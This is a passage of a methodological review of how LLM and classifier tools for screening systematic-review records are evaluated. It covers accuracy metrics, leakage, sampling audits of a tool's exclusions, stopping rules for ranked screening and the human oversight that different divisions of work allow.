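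Identifying randomised trials is a narrower task than judging eligibility. *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis* (Ruan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on 1,000 retracted articles, 500 of which were randomised trials. RobotSearch, a classifier trained on Cochrane Crowd data, missed 6.4% of the trials and wrongly kept 22.2% of the other papers. ChatGPT 4.0, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 missed between 7.8% and 13.0% of the trials and wrongly kept less than 4% of the other papers. The prompt used with these four models may explain some of the misses, because it told them to answer "no" when the information was insufficient, whereas human screeners keep doubtful records.

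| Tool | Test records | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 32,357 from 5 reviews | Original reviews, after full text | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 736 from 16 Cochrane reviews | Original reviews, after full text | 99.7% | 49.3% |
| Voting among open-weight models (*SciLitBench*) | 1,800 from 1 review | The researchers' own labels | 100% | 92–93% (calculated) |
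| Robot Screener | 1,307 from 1 review | Finished human review | 82–87% | Not reported |
| RobotSearch, trials only | 1,000 retracted papers | Two methodologists | 93.6% | 77.8% |
| Four LLMs, trials only | 1,000 retracted papers | Two methodologists | 87.0–92.2% | 96.2–97.2% |

Newer models have replaced every proprietary LLM in the table, so the figures are out of date, but the current models do not necessarily miss fewer studies. In the software engineering comparison by Huotala and colleagues, the newer models missed more eligible papers on average than the older ones.

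### Few eligible studies

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is as poor a measure as the total error rate when few records are eligible. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test in which the small model Gemma 7B judged 4,496 records, 172 of them eligible. The model rejected every record and still scored 96.2% accuracy. The 94% accuracy that Nested Knowledge reports therefore doesn't establish whether its tool is very good or very bad.

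Precision depends heavily on how common eligible records are. In the test by Ruan and colleagues, RobotSearch kept 468 of 500 trials and 111 of 500 other papers, a precision of 81%. But those samples came from a collection with 779 trials and 7,595 other papers. At the same error rates, the tool would keep about 729 trials and 1,686 other papers from the whole collection, and its precision would fall to 30%. The sample of 736 Cochrane abstracts is similarly unrepresentative, since 45% of them were eligible.

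Sensitivity is also hard to estimate precisely when few studies are eligible. A tool that finds 19 of 20 eligible studies has an estimated sensitivity of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to almost 100%. Adding 10,000 ineligible records to the test would make the specificity estimate more precise but would not narrow that interval.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a tool receives information about the right answers before it is tested. LLMs are trained on public text, which may include the reviews that researchers later use to test them. A published review lists its included studies, so a model might keep the exercise trial because the trial's name appeared in such a list in its training data, but that information would not be available for a new review.

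Researchers can reduce this risk by testing on reviews published after the model's training. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on LLM screening and found one retrospective study that had done so. Seven others used public benchmarks without mentioning the problem. The 16 Cochrane reviews in the GPT-5 and Gemini test came out in May and June 2025, probably too late to be in either model's training data. Some risk remains, because Cochrane often updates reviews, and an earlier version may list many of the same studies.

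Leakage can also happen when a team tests a prompt, rewrites it after looking at the misses, and tests it again on the same records. Suppose 50 of the records are eligible, and every version of the prompt has a true sensitivity of 94%. Any one version has a 4.5% chance of finding all 50. If the team tries 20 versions and the versions' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one finds all 50 is about 60%. Different versions of a prompt make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the best score would still tend to overstate the true sensitivity.

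The safeguard is to lock the test set by setting aside some records until the prompt is final. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) assessed 229 studies that tested LLMs on 440 review tasks, such as screening and data extraction. For all but one of the tasks (99.8%), researchers did not report locking the test set before tuning their prompts. Some may have done so without reporting it, but readers cannot tell which.

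Lai and colleagues also scored how completely each study reported its methods, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.52 across all items, but only 0.30 for model details and 0.12 for the protocol. Without a protocol, nobody can check whether the researchers chose their main measure or cut-off after seeing the results. The claims in most of the studies were cautious. Researchers described the tool as ready for practical use in 47.5% of tasks, nearly always with qualifications. Christian Cao, who led the work on otto-SR, co-wrote this assessment.

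The *SciLitBench* results show that a perfect test score can overstate how reliably a tool finds eligible studies. The researchers fixed their prompts before the evaluation, but they chose the voting rule because it found every eligible record in the test set, of which there were at most 52. They then applied the rule to 40,981 more records. It rejected 36,816 and kept 4,165, of which people judged 1,767 eligible. When the researchers reread 500 of the rejected records, they found two eligible ones.

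Two in 500 is 0.4%. At that rate, about 147 of the 36,816 records would be eligible, and the rule's sensitivity on the new records would be about 92%. Because this estimate is based on only two records, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%. Few other evaluations allow even this check, because their researchers did not both apply the tool to new records and reread some of the rejections.

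### Human decisions as the standard

Evaluations usually treat human reviewers' decisions as correct, although in the trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, reviewers working alone missed 13% of relevant studies. Suppose the reviewers overlooked an eligible trial. A tool that includes it is marked as making a false inclusion, while a tool that also overlooks it is credited with a correct rejection. This scoring therefore overrates tools that repeat human mistakes and underrates tools that correct them.

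In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Scoring it against the original lists would have counted the 50 additional studies as mistakes, but two people reviewed every discrepancy, so these studies counted as correct. Some of them may have been published after the original searches, because Cao and colleagues updated the reviews as well as reproducing them.

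Whether a tool outperforms people also depends on which people it is compared with. Otto-SR's sensitivity of 96.7% is 15 percentage points higher than that of the graduate-level researchers in the same study, but slightly lower than the 97.5% that pairs of volunteers achieved in Gartlehner's trial. The two studies used different records and reference standards, so neither comparison settles whether Otto-SR outperforms people.

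Reference standards based on full texts also understate specificity, because a tool that reads only abstracts should keep doubtful records, as human screeners do. The 49.3% specificity for GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore probably too low.

### The reviews behind an average

Covidence developed a feature in which an LLM read a review's criteria and excluded clearly irrelevant records before anyone screened them. Reviewers could inspect and reverse the exclusions, but the company did not expect them to check every one. In development, the feature had a sensitivity of 98.6% and reduced the screening workload by an estimated 18%. Covidence then gave it to a group of customers to use in their own reviews.

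The average sensitivity in those reviews was 98%, but in some it was as low as 66%. One poor result has little effect on an average across many reviews. For example, if a tool finds 99.7% of the eligible studies in 19 reviews and 66% in the twentieth, its average is still 98%, but the twentieth review misses about a third of its eligible studies.

Covidence found that performance depended heavily on how teams wrote their eligibility criteria, and it could not predict which reviews would have poor results, so it decided not to release the feature. It did release Cochrane's RCT classifier, which performs the same task in every review and does not have to interpret eligibility criteria. It limits the classifier to medical and healthcare reviews because the training data were biomedical. Covidence was reporting on its own product and did not give the number of reviews in the trial, but it had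 little reason to invent a result that led it to withhold a feature.

The drop to 66% also shows that a good published average doesn't guarantee a tool will work well for a particular team. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, says in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that the evidence does not support a blanket roll-out of any of these tools. She says teams need to validate a tool in the specific review before they use it, which they can do on a sample of their own records.

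### Counting lost evidence

Madeyski and colleagues recommend that evaluations report lost evidence, the share of eligible studies that the tool rejected. This equals 1 minus the sensitivity, but "63% of the evidence lost" is harder to overlook than a low score among many measures. They also want researchers to publish the full table of right and wrong decisions for every model, prompt and review. Only 7 of the 29 papers they examined had done so. Five papers claimed to measure workload savings, but none weighed the savings against the lost studies.

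The largest review in a benchmark from software engineering illustrates what such a table reveals. It had 9,695 records, of which 515 were eligible. All four models are from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Eligible, kept | Eligible, lost | Ineligible, kept | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 94.4% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 94.3% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
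| GPT-4o | 485 | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.093 | 0.228 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest accuracy, although it lost nearly two thirds of the eligible papers. GPT-4.1 mini has the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the score that Huotala and colleagues used:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

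Here TP is the number of eligible records kept, FN eligible records lost, FP ineligible records kept and TN ineligible records rejected. The formula treats losing an eligible study and reading an ineligible one as equally bad, so Madeyski and colleagues propose multiplying TP and FN by a weight, normally 10, before applying it. The weighted version gives GPT-4o the highest score and penalises GPT-4.1 nano, which lost even fewer eligible papers but kept almost every record.

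Madeyski and colleagues admit that they have no independent rationale for the weight of 10, and one of the papers they reviewed used 30. They found that the weighted and unweighted scores gave different winners in 12 of 22 reviews, and that a weight of 7 was enough to change the winner in each of those 12. Readers can apply their own weight using the full table.

A tool can still get a better weighted score while losing more eligible papers. In another example from *LLM4SCREENLIT*, ChatGPT-4 screened 134 records with two different cut-offs. The stricter cut-off lost 16 eligible papers instead of 14 but wrongly kept 17 papers instead of 35, and its weighted MCC was better (0.330 against 0.195). A team that puts completeness first might reasonably choose the other cut-off. Setting a maximum for lost evidence helps here, and Madeyski and colleagues also advise teams to do this before they test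 a tool on their own review. If the tool exceeds the maximum, the team should change the prompt or model, or go back to human screening.

In the study that prompted *LLM4SCREENLIT*, researchers left records out of their calculations when the tool gave no usable answer, so an eligible study on which the model failed counted as neither found nor lost. Madeyski and colleagues finally recommend sending these records to a person and counting them as kept, which adds to the workload but loses no evidence. They also ask researchers to report how often the tool fails in this way.

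### What one lost trial can do

Suppose three small trials in the falls review have log risk ratios of −0.30, −0.25 and −0.20, each with a standard error of 0.15. The risk ratio is the risk of falling with exercise divided by the risk without it, and reviewers pool its logarithm. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, about 44 here. The pooled value is −0.25 with a standard error of 0.087, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92). The review would report that exercise reduces the risk of falling by about a fifth.

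Suppose the tool had wrongly rejected a fourth, larger trial with a log risk ratio of +0.05 and a standard error of 0.08. Its weight is 156, more than the other three combined. With this trial included, the pooled risk ratio is 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03). The interval now includes 1, so the result is compatible with exercise having no effect. A random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between trials, gives 0.86 (0.72 to 1.04), which also includes 1.

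The tool found three of four eligible trials, a sensitivity of 75%. If only the three small trials had been eligible and the tool had missed the one at −0.20, its sensitivity would have been only 67%, but the pooled risk ratio would have been 0.76 (0.62 to 0.94), almost the same as with all three. The harm from missing a study depends on its size and result, which no measure of screening accuracy includes.

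It would be worse if a tool tended to miss studies with a particular kind of result. Cochrane's editor-in-chief raises this worry in Nature's *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026). Most of the tools Cochrane has looked at come from private companies and run on proprietary models, so nobody can check whether one disproportionately includes trials that favour a particular drug company. The article gives no evidence that any tool does this.

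There is little evidence on how often lost studies change a review's conclusions. In the new meta-analyses for the 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR reproduced and updated, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. This shows that a different set of studies can change conclusions fairly often. It does not measure the harm from the tool's mistakes, because people checked otto-SR's output before Cao and colleagues ran the analyses, and otto-SR's data extraction also affected the results.

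Some losses at the abstract stage do not change which studies a review finally includes. In two software engineering reviews that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT-4 rejected 51 papers that people had kept after title and abstract screening. Only six were still counted as losses after full-text screening, presumably because people would have rejected most of the others at that point.

### Cochrane's own test

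Gerald Gartlehner, who leads Cochrane's evaluation of AI tools, says in a Cochrane interview that many people accept AI as long as it does not affect a review's findings, but that nobody has quantified this risk. The evaluation, called CESAR, is meant to do so. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in August 2026, and the results are still to come.

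CESAR borrows its design from the platform trials of the COVID-19 pandemic, which tested several treatments against one shared control group and could add or drop treatments along the way. CESAR tests AI tools instead of treatments, and its control is the usual work of two human reviewers. In 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, it will compare conventional, AI-assisted and fully automated abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Because the reviews are still in progress, no published list of included studies exists for the new records, which removes one source of leakage.

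Developers submitted 48 tools for the study. Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge and put five more on a reserve list. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, slides for the US National Academies, that RTI International, one of his two employers, bought an equity stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal ties to either company. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, fund the study.

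The researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to test how stable the results are. They will also trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and the ratings of how certain the evidence is. They will drop a tool if its measured screening sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Both limits come from a survey of people in the field, in which three quarters of respondents expected sensitivity above 80% and one quarter expected it above 95%.

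These limits remove only tools that clearly fall short. A tool that found 45 of 50 eligible studies would have a sensitivity of 90%, with a confidence interval from about 78% to 97%, so it would stay in. Staying in CESAR is therefore weaker evidence than meeting the 99% sensitivity that Cochrane required of its RCT classifier. The study is also small, so it could miss changed conclusions. If a tool's errors changed the findings of one review in ten, there would be about a one in five chance that none of 15 reviews showed it.

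## Checking a tool's exclusions by sampling

A review team can check a tool's exclusions without knowing how the tool works. The team draws a random sample of the rejected records, has experts judge them against the protocol, and uses the result to calculate how many eligible studies the tool could have missed. The method works equally well for an LLM, a classifier or a human screener, because it uses only the records and the decisions made about them.

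The sample has to come from the rejected records. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only the records a tool kept can never put an upper limit on the number of eligible records it rejected. The proof compares two cases with identical kept records. Every rejected record is ineligible in the first case and eligible in the second. A method that reads only the kept records must give the same answer in both cases, so its answer has to allow for the second.

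### Three hundred records out of 9,000

In the example of 10,000 records, the tool kept 95 eligible records and rejected 9,000 records, five of which were eligible. Suppose the team draws 300 of the rejected records at random and the experts find none eligible.

The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, gives the chance of such a clean sample. If M eligible records are hidden among N rejected ones, a sample of n contains none of them with probability

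P(none) = C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each hidden study has a 1 in 30 chance of landing in a sample of 300 from 9,000. With five hidden studies, all five stay out of the sample 84% of the time. With 50 hidden studies, the sample is still clean 18% of the time.

By convention, an auditor with 95% confidence rules out any number of losses that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. A clean sample would occur 5.2% of the time with 87 losses and just under 5% of the time with 88, so the team can rule out 88 or more losses but not 87. If the tool did lose 87, its sensitivity was 95 / (95 + 87), or 52%.

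A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If a sample of n records contains no eligible ones, the eligible share of the whole pile is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here 3/300 is 1%, so the upper limit is about 90 eligible records among the 9,000.

The tool could have missed up to 90 studies, almost as many as the 95 it found. Reporting only that at most 1% of its exclusions were wrong would be accurate but misleadingly reassuring.

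A sample of 300 is also too small to estimate a small number of losses accurately. Each eligible record in it represents 30 in the pile, so the estimate can only be zero or a multiple of 30. If the experts find one eligible record, the upper limit rises from 87 losses to about 140.

### What a tighter limit costs

The table shows what the team could conclude from clean samples of different sizes. The hours are for one reviewer at 0.9 minutes per record.

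| Rejected records read, none eligible | Hours | Losses still possible | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.5 | 87 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 25 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 11 | 90% |
| 3,540 | 53 | 5 | 95% |
| 8,550 | 128 | 0 | 100% |

The team must read about 3,540 records, nearly two fifths of those the tool excluded, to rule out six or more losses. Ruling out even one loss requires reading 95% of the excluded records, which removes most of the reason for using the tool.

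Even these figures assume that the sample contains no wrongly excluded studies, which is unlikely at the larger sizes. The tool in the example lost five studies. A sample of 3,540 would contain about two of them on average, and only 8% of such samples would contain none. If the experts found two, the upper limit would be 13 losses, and the lowest possible sensitivity would be 88%. So 53 hours of reading would usually fail to confirm the tool's true sensitivity of 95%.

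The sample has to be large because eligible studies are rare. If the tool had found 950 eligible studies instead of 95, the same 87 possible losses would mean a sensitivity of at least 92%, and a sample of 300 records might be enough. Most health reviews are closer to the original example, since only about three in every hundred search results are eligible.

A cleverer way of choosing records doesn't remove this cost. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate the least that any valid audit must read, even one that picks each record in light of the previous verdicts:

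(1 − β − δ) × N / m

Here m is the number of losses to rule out, δ is the chance of wrongly approving a tool that lost that many, and β is the chance of failing to approve a tool that lost none. With 9,000 rejected records, m = 6, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, an audit must check at least 1,275 records on average. It can check fewer only by assuming something about where the lost studies are, and its result is then only as reliable as that assumption.

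The team must also finalize the tool and the audit plan before anyone sees the sample verdicts. If the experts find a lost study and the team rewrites its prompt to catch similar ones, the old sample is a poor test of the new prompt, because the team fitted the prompt to that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend drawing a fresh sample, which means repeating the audit.

### A test from the law courts

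Lawyers used this kind of sample before review teams did. In American lawsuits, each side must find and hand over relevant documents, sometimes from among millions, and the other side cannot see what the search left out. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, proposed a measure called elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

Roitblat borrowed the procedure from quality control in factories. The lawyers read a random sample of the rejected documents, and the search passes only if the sample contains nothing relevant. If it does contain something, they revise the search and draw a new sample. The number of documents to read is

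n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the highest elusion they will accept and α is 1 minus the confidence level. For an elusion of 2% and 98% confidence, n is 194, which Roitblat rounds up to 200.

Elusion does not depend on the size of the collection, which Roitblat counted as an advantage, but this can mislead a review team. An elusion of 2% among 9,000 rejected records would be 180 missed studies, nearly twice as many as the tool found, and the same percentage of a larger set would be even more.

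In 2018, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted this test in a case about the price of a drug. The judge found a random sample of the rejected documents reasonable and proportionate (*Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information*). The plaintiffs had asked for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which takes a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the legal field.

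In a 2023 dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, reproduced by FindLaw, a sample of 2,397 from 590,706 rejected documents contained two relevant ones. That suggests about 490 relevant documents among all those rejected, though at 95% confidence there could have been as many as about 1,550. Courts require only a reasonable search, not a perfect one, but a single missing trial can change the result of a meta-analysis.

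### When to stop reading a ranked list

With active learning, the rejected records are those ranked below the point where the team stops reading. Many teams stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, often 50. This rule is easy to apply in any software, but it gives no guarantee about how many relevant records remain unread.

Suppose a team stops screening after 50 irrelevant records in a row, with 8,000 still unread. The tool ranked those 50 as more likely to be eligible than the unread records. If the ranking is good, the run is much stronger evidence that few eligible studies remain than a random sample of 50 irrelevant records would be. For a random sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 6% eligible among the unread records, which is more than 450 studies.

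When the ranking is poor, a run of irrelevant records may only mean that the tool has ranked other relevant records lower. In the falls review, for instance, the queue could run out of balance-class trials and show nothing relevant for a while before reaching a group of nursing-home trials that use different vocabulary. *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening* explains that the same rule can stop a review too early when the ranking is poor and too late when it is good. Each review has a right run length, but Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, point out that the team cannot know it in advance.

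Another approach is to read a random sample first, use it to estimate the total number of eligible records, and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how this would work for 20,000 records, 500 of them eligible, with a starting sample of 1,000. The team would stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate would be so high that the team would read every record without reaching its goal. The method would save work and reach the target only 23% of the time.

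Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical criterion instead, which applies the hypergeometric test to the unread records. The team chooses a target sensitivity, τ, and a confidence level, and reads ranked records until few new ones are eligible. It then stops following the ranking and reads the remaining records in random order. At each point it works out the smallest number of eligible records that could have been left when random reading began if the target has not yet been met:

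K = ⌊ s/τ − a + 1 ⌋

Here s is the number of eligible records found so far, a is the number found before random reading began, and the brackets mean rounding down. The team calculates the probability of finding so few eligible records if K had been left, and stops reading when that probability falls below 5%.

Suppose a team has read 1,000 of 10,000 ranked records and found 95 eligible ones. With a target of 95%, K is 95/0.95 − 95 + 1 = 6. The team must rule out six or more eligible records among the 9,000 unread ones, which again takes about 3,540 random records if none of them is eligible. If one is eligible, K rises to 7 and the required sample to about 4,700.

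In a version that takes less work, the team never reads records at random. The software treats the most recently read ranked records as if they were a random sample, tries every possible starting point for that sample, and stops when the lowest probability falls below 5%. This is cautious as long as the records the tool shows next are at least as likely to be eligible as those it leaves for later. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran both versions and the simpler rules 100 times on each of 21 finished reviews, with a target of 95%.

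| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Mean work saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Statistical criterion, random reading | 3.3% | 15% |
| Statistical criterion, ranked reading | 0.95% | 17% |

The statistical criterion loses more than half of the apparent saving, and it saves least where eligible records are rare. One software engineering review had 5,999 records, 47 of them eligible, and screening in ranked order had found 45 of these with 5,029 records still unread. To stop there, the team would have had to rule out that three eligible records remained, which takes a random sample of about 3,180 unread records containing none. In a review of proton beam therapy with 240 eligible records, the team would have had to rule out 13 among 3,369 unread records, which takes a sample of about 690.

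Checking the probability after every record also makes a low value more likely to appear by chance. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not correct for this mathematically. They argue from the low miss rates in their tests that it matters little in practice.

### The SAFE procedure

Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, combine several simple rules, so that one can catch what another misses. The team starts by reading a random 1% of the records, which trains the tool and gives a rough estimate of how many eligible records there are. It then reads ranked records until four conditions hold:

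- It has found every key paper on a list drawn up beforehand.
- It has read at least twice as many records as the estimated number of eligible ones.
- It has read at least 10% of all records.
- The last 50 records were all irrelevant.

Next the team switches to a different kind of model, such as a neural network, to reorder the unread records, and keeps reading until it has again seen 50 irrelevant ones in a row. Finally, another reviewer rereads the excluded records that a model ranks as most likely to be eligible. Boetje and van de Schoot discussed the plan with 26 specialists and present all the numbers as examples for teams to adjust. *The AI risk repository*, a review that catalogues risks from artificial intelligence, used the four conditions with a random start of 264 records.

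For the 10,000-record example, SAFE would start with 100 random records. About one would be eligible, suggesting a total of 100. The second condition would then require screening 200 records, but the third would already require 1,000, so the team would depend on the key papers, the 10% minimum and the run of 50. Switching models is probably the most useful part, because a model that represents the text differently can find studies the first one ranked too low. But SAFE does not estimate how many studies the team may still have missed. Boetje and van de Schoot avoided statistical methods because non-specialists find them hard to use, and they did not compare SAFE with other rules.

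### How the rules performed in 2026

The largest recent test is in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall et al., 2026), which simulated ranked screening 223 times on 81 finished datasets and applied 15 stopping methods with many settings. The table shows some of the results, with a 95% target for methods that allow one. Extra reading is the share of the remaining records that the team would have read after reaching the target.

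| Method | Runs that missed the target | Mean sensitivity at the stop | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of irrelevant records in a row | No target | 34% | Not given |
| Irrelevant run set as a share of the dataset | No target | 35% | Not given |
| Estimate from a random starting sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's criterion | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Planted known studies | 0% | 100% | 52% |

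Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's criterion was the only method that never stopped short of its target at any setting, but it usually stopped late. With a perfect stopping point, half of the simulations would have reached 99% of the eligible records after screening 49% of the dataset or less.

Stopping after a run of irrelevant records gave much worse results here than in the 2020 test. These results average over all the run lengths that Repke and colleagues tried, so a team that required a long run might do better. In at least a tenth of the simulations, though, the rule stopped the review when it had found almost no eligible records.

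The paper discloses that Müller-Hansen is an author of both the winning criterion and the test. Repke and colleagues left out datasets with fewer than 1,000 records or less than 1% eligible, so their results are weak evidence about reviews with very few eligible studies, where the criterion saves the least screening work. They also did not test SAFE. Of the major screening platforms they looked at, only NACSOS, which some of them help develop, had a statistical stopping criterion built in. Some others did not display the figures a team would need to calculate one elsewhere.

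Two papers from June 2026 question whether to use a sensitivity target at all. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when there is enough evidence for the decision the review is meant to inform, because reading more records may not change the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the cost of screening more records against the value of a better decision.

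Under such rules, a team may stop because the answer looks settled, before reaching the study that would change it. In the falls example, a team that stopped because the three small trials agreed would have missed the larger one that changed the result.

### Cheaper checks

A full random audit of the example takes more work than most teams will do. Several easier checks can find wrongly excluded studies, but none can establish a firm upper limit on how many remain.

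One way to check a tool is to plant known eligible studies among the records and count how many it keeps. If it keeps all 20 planted studies, and they are typical of all eligible studies, its sensitivity is at least 86% at 95% confidence, however many records there are. But known studies are rarely typical, because they tend to be well cited and clearly written. Specialists consulted by Boetje and van de Schoot also warned that experts may name their colleagues' papers, and an LLM may recognise a famous trial from its training data. The team could find 20 eligible studies by reading randomly chosen records, but if 1% of records are eligible, it would have to read about 2,000. Reading that many rejected records instead could show a sensitivity of at least 90%.

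Checking the reference lists of included studies takes little effort and uses information the tool did not have. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, found 103 eligible articles through their search and screening and nine more in reference lists. Such a count does not distinguish studies the search never returned from studies that screening rejected. A team can separate them by looking up each new article in its original search results. The check still misses studies that nobody has cited.

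The team can also read more of the rejected records that scored just below the cut-off, where mistakes should be most common. Suppose it reads all 1,000 records nearest the cut-off and finds four of the five lost studies, then samples 300 of the other 8,000 and finds none. This takes about 20 hours and recovers most of the lost studies. But there could still be as many as 77 among the 8,000, so the upper limit on losses is hardly lower than before.

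The team must also calculate results for the two groups separately. If it combined them, it would extrapolate from four eligible records in 1,300 to 28 eligible records lost among 9,000, when the best estimate is the four it has already found.

Reading only the records near the cut-off misses studies that the tool scored far below it, such as a randomised trial whose abstract does not mention randomisation. Low scores are also not always informative. Repke and colleagues note that some models give nearly all the remaining records scores close to zero, and ranking them by the tiny differences between them may be little better than chance.

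Reviewers can find some of these confident mistakes by running a second tool and reading only the records on which the two disagree. If the second tool keeps 600 of the 9,000 rejected records, checking them takes nine hours. This method misses mistakes that both tools make, and the two GPT-5.4 runs in the gaze review often made the same ones. Tools that work differently, such as a word-based classifier and an LLM, should share fewer mistakes, but few disagreements could still mean either that both tools are right or that both are wrong.

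### The people who judge the sample

All the limits above assume that the experts recognise every eligible study in the sample. In the trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, single reviewers kept only 86.6% of relevant studies. If the judges miss studies at that rate, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 100 losses instead of 87, and ruling out six losses takes about 4,100 records instead of 3,540. Two independent judges would bring the figures close to the original ones but double the hours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to adjust the limit if the team knows the lowest sensitivity its judges could have. The team can estimate sensitivity by hiding some known eligible studies in the sample, but the estimate will be too high if those studies are easy to recognise.

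Judges can also make the same mistake as the tool. If the protocol says "older adults" and the judges read this as 65 or over, as the LLM did, they will confirm the rejection of the exercise trial, whose participants had a mean age of 63, and the audit will not count it as a wrongful exclusion. Sampling more records would not help, because every judge would read the term the same way. An outsider who works from the protocol alone is more likely to notice the ambiguity.

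Judges need the full text of doubtful records, since an abstract may not show whether the tool was wrong to exclude them. The exercise trial has a 1 in 30 chance of appearing in a sample of 300 records. If it does, the judges should obtain the article, because rejecting the trial on the abstract alone would repeat the decision they are supposed to be checking.

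## How experts can keep real oversight of a tool's decisions

Checking a sample of exclusions measures a tool's mistakes only if the reviewers form their own opinion of each record. How freely they can do this depends on how the team divides the work between people and software. The table compares four common arrangements for the example of 10,000 records, of which the tool kept 1,000. It assumes 0.9 minutes per record and two human reviewers, except where the tool replaces one or both.

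| Arrangement | Records people read | Reading time | What no person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool orders the records, people read all | 10,000, each twice | 300 hours | Nothing |
| Tool replaces the second reviewer | 10,000, each once | 150 hours, plus disagreements | The reviewer's rejections, where the tool agrees |
| Tool rejects, people check what it keeps | 1,000, each twice | 30 hours | 9,000 rejections |
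| Tool decides alone | None | None | All 10,000 decisions |

### What the expert sees and never sees

When a tool only ranks the records, it cannot exclude anything. The team saves no reading, but it finds most of the eligible studies early and can request their full texts while screening continues. The low rankings that Sung and colleagues found for some eligible studies do no harm here, because people read every record. However, Abogunrin and colleagues report a concern that a record's rank may influence the decision about it. A reviewer who opens the exercise trial (mean age 63) at position 9,000 knows that the software ranked it as probably irrelevant, even if the program hides its ratings. Shuffling the records would remove this hint, but the team would then find the eligible ones later.

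When the tool replaces the second reviewer, one person and the tool judge every record separately, and someone settles the disagreements. Yamoah and colleagues call this "AI in the loop". Suppose the person misses 13.4% of eligible studies, as single reviewers did in the trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, and the tool misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both would miss only 0.7% of eligible studies, so a review with 100 eligible studies would probably lose one or none. No second person checks the records that both reject.

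Some teams replace both human reviewers with LLMs. For *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching, two LLMs screened titles and abstracts without access to each other's answers, and people judged the records on which the models disagreed. With this design, nobody reads the records that both models reject unless the team adds another check.

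Yamoah and colleagues use "human in the loop" to mean that the tool screens first and a person then reviews its work. The term may overstate that person's oversight if they see only the articles the tool kept. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a guideline for AI-assisted reviews, cites a review of opioid policies in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, leaving 1,738, or one in 25, for people to assess. A validation study for that review estimated that GPT-4 made no false exclusions, with an upper confidence limit of 5%.

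The HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon, which regularly updates reviews on subjects such as depression prevention in schools, piloted DistillerSR to see whether it could classify the "obvious" records and free its reviewers for the rest. A tool can be just as definite about a borderline record as about an easy one, so an arrangement that seems to remove only the easy cases may remove harder ones too. In the invented decision record for the exercise trial, for example, the LLM answered a plain "no" on age.

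If the tool decides alone, it also judges the full texts, and the expert sees only a list of included studies. Someone who knows the field might spot a study that does not belong, but noticing a missing one is much harder because they must already know it exists.

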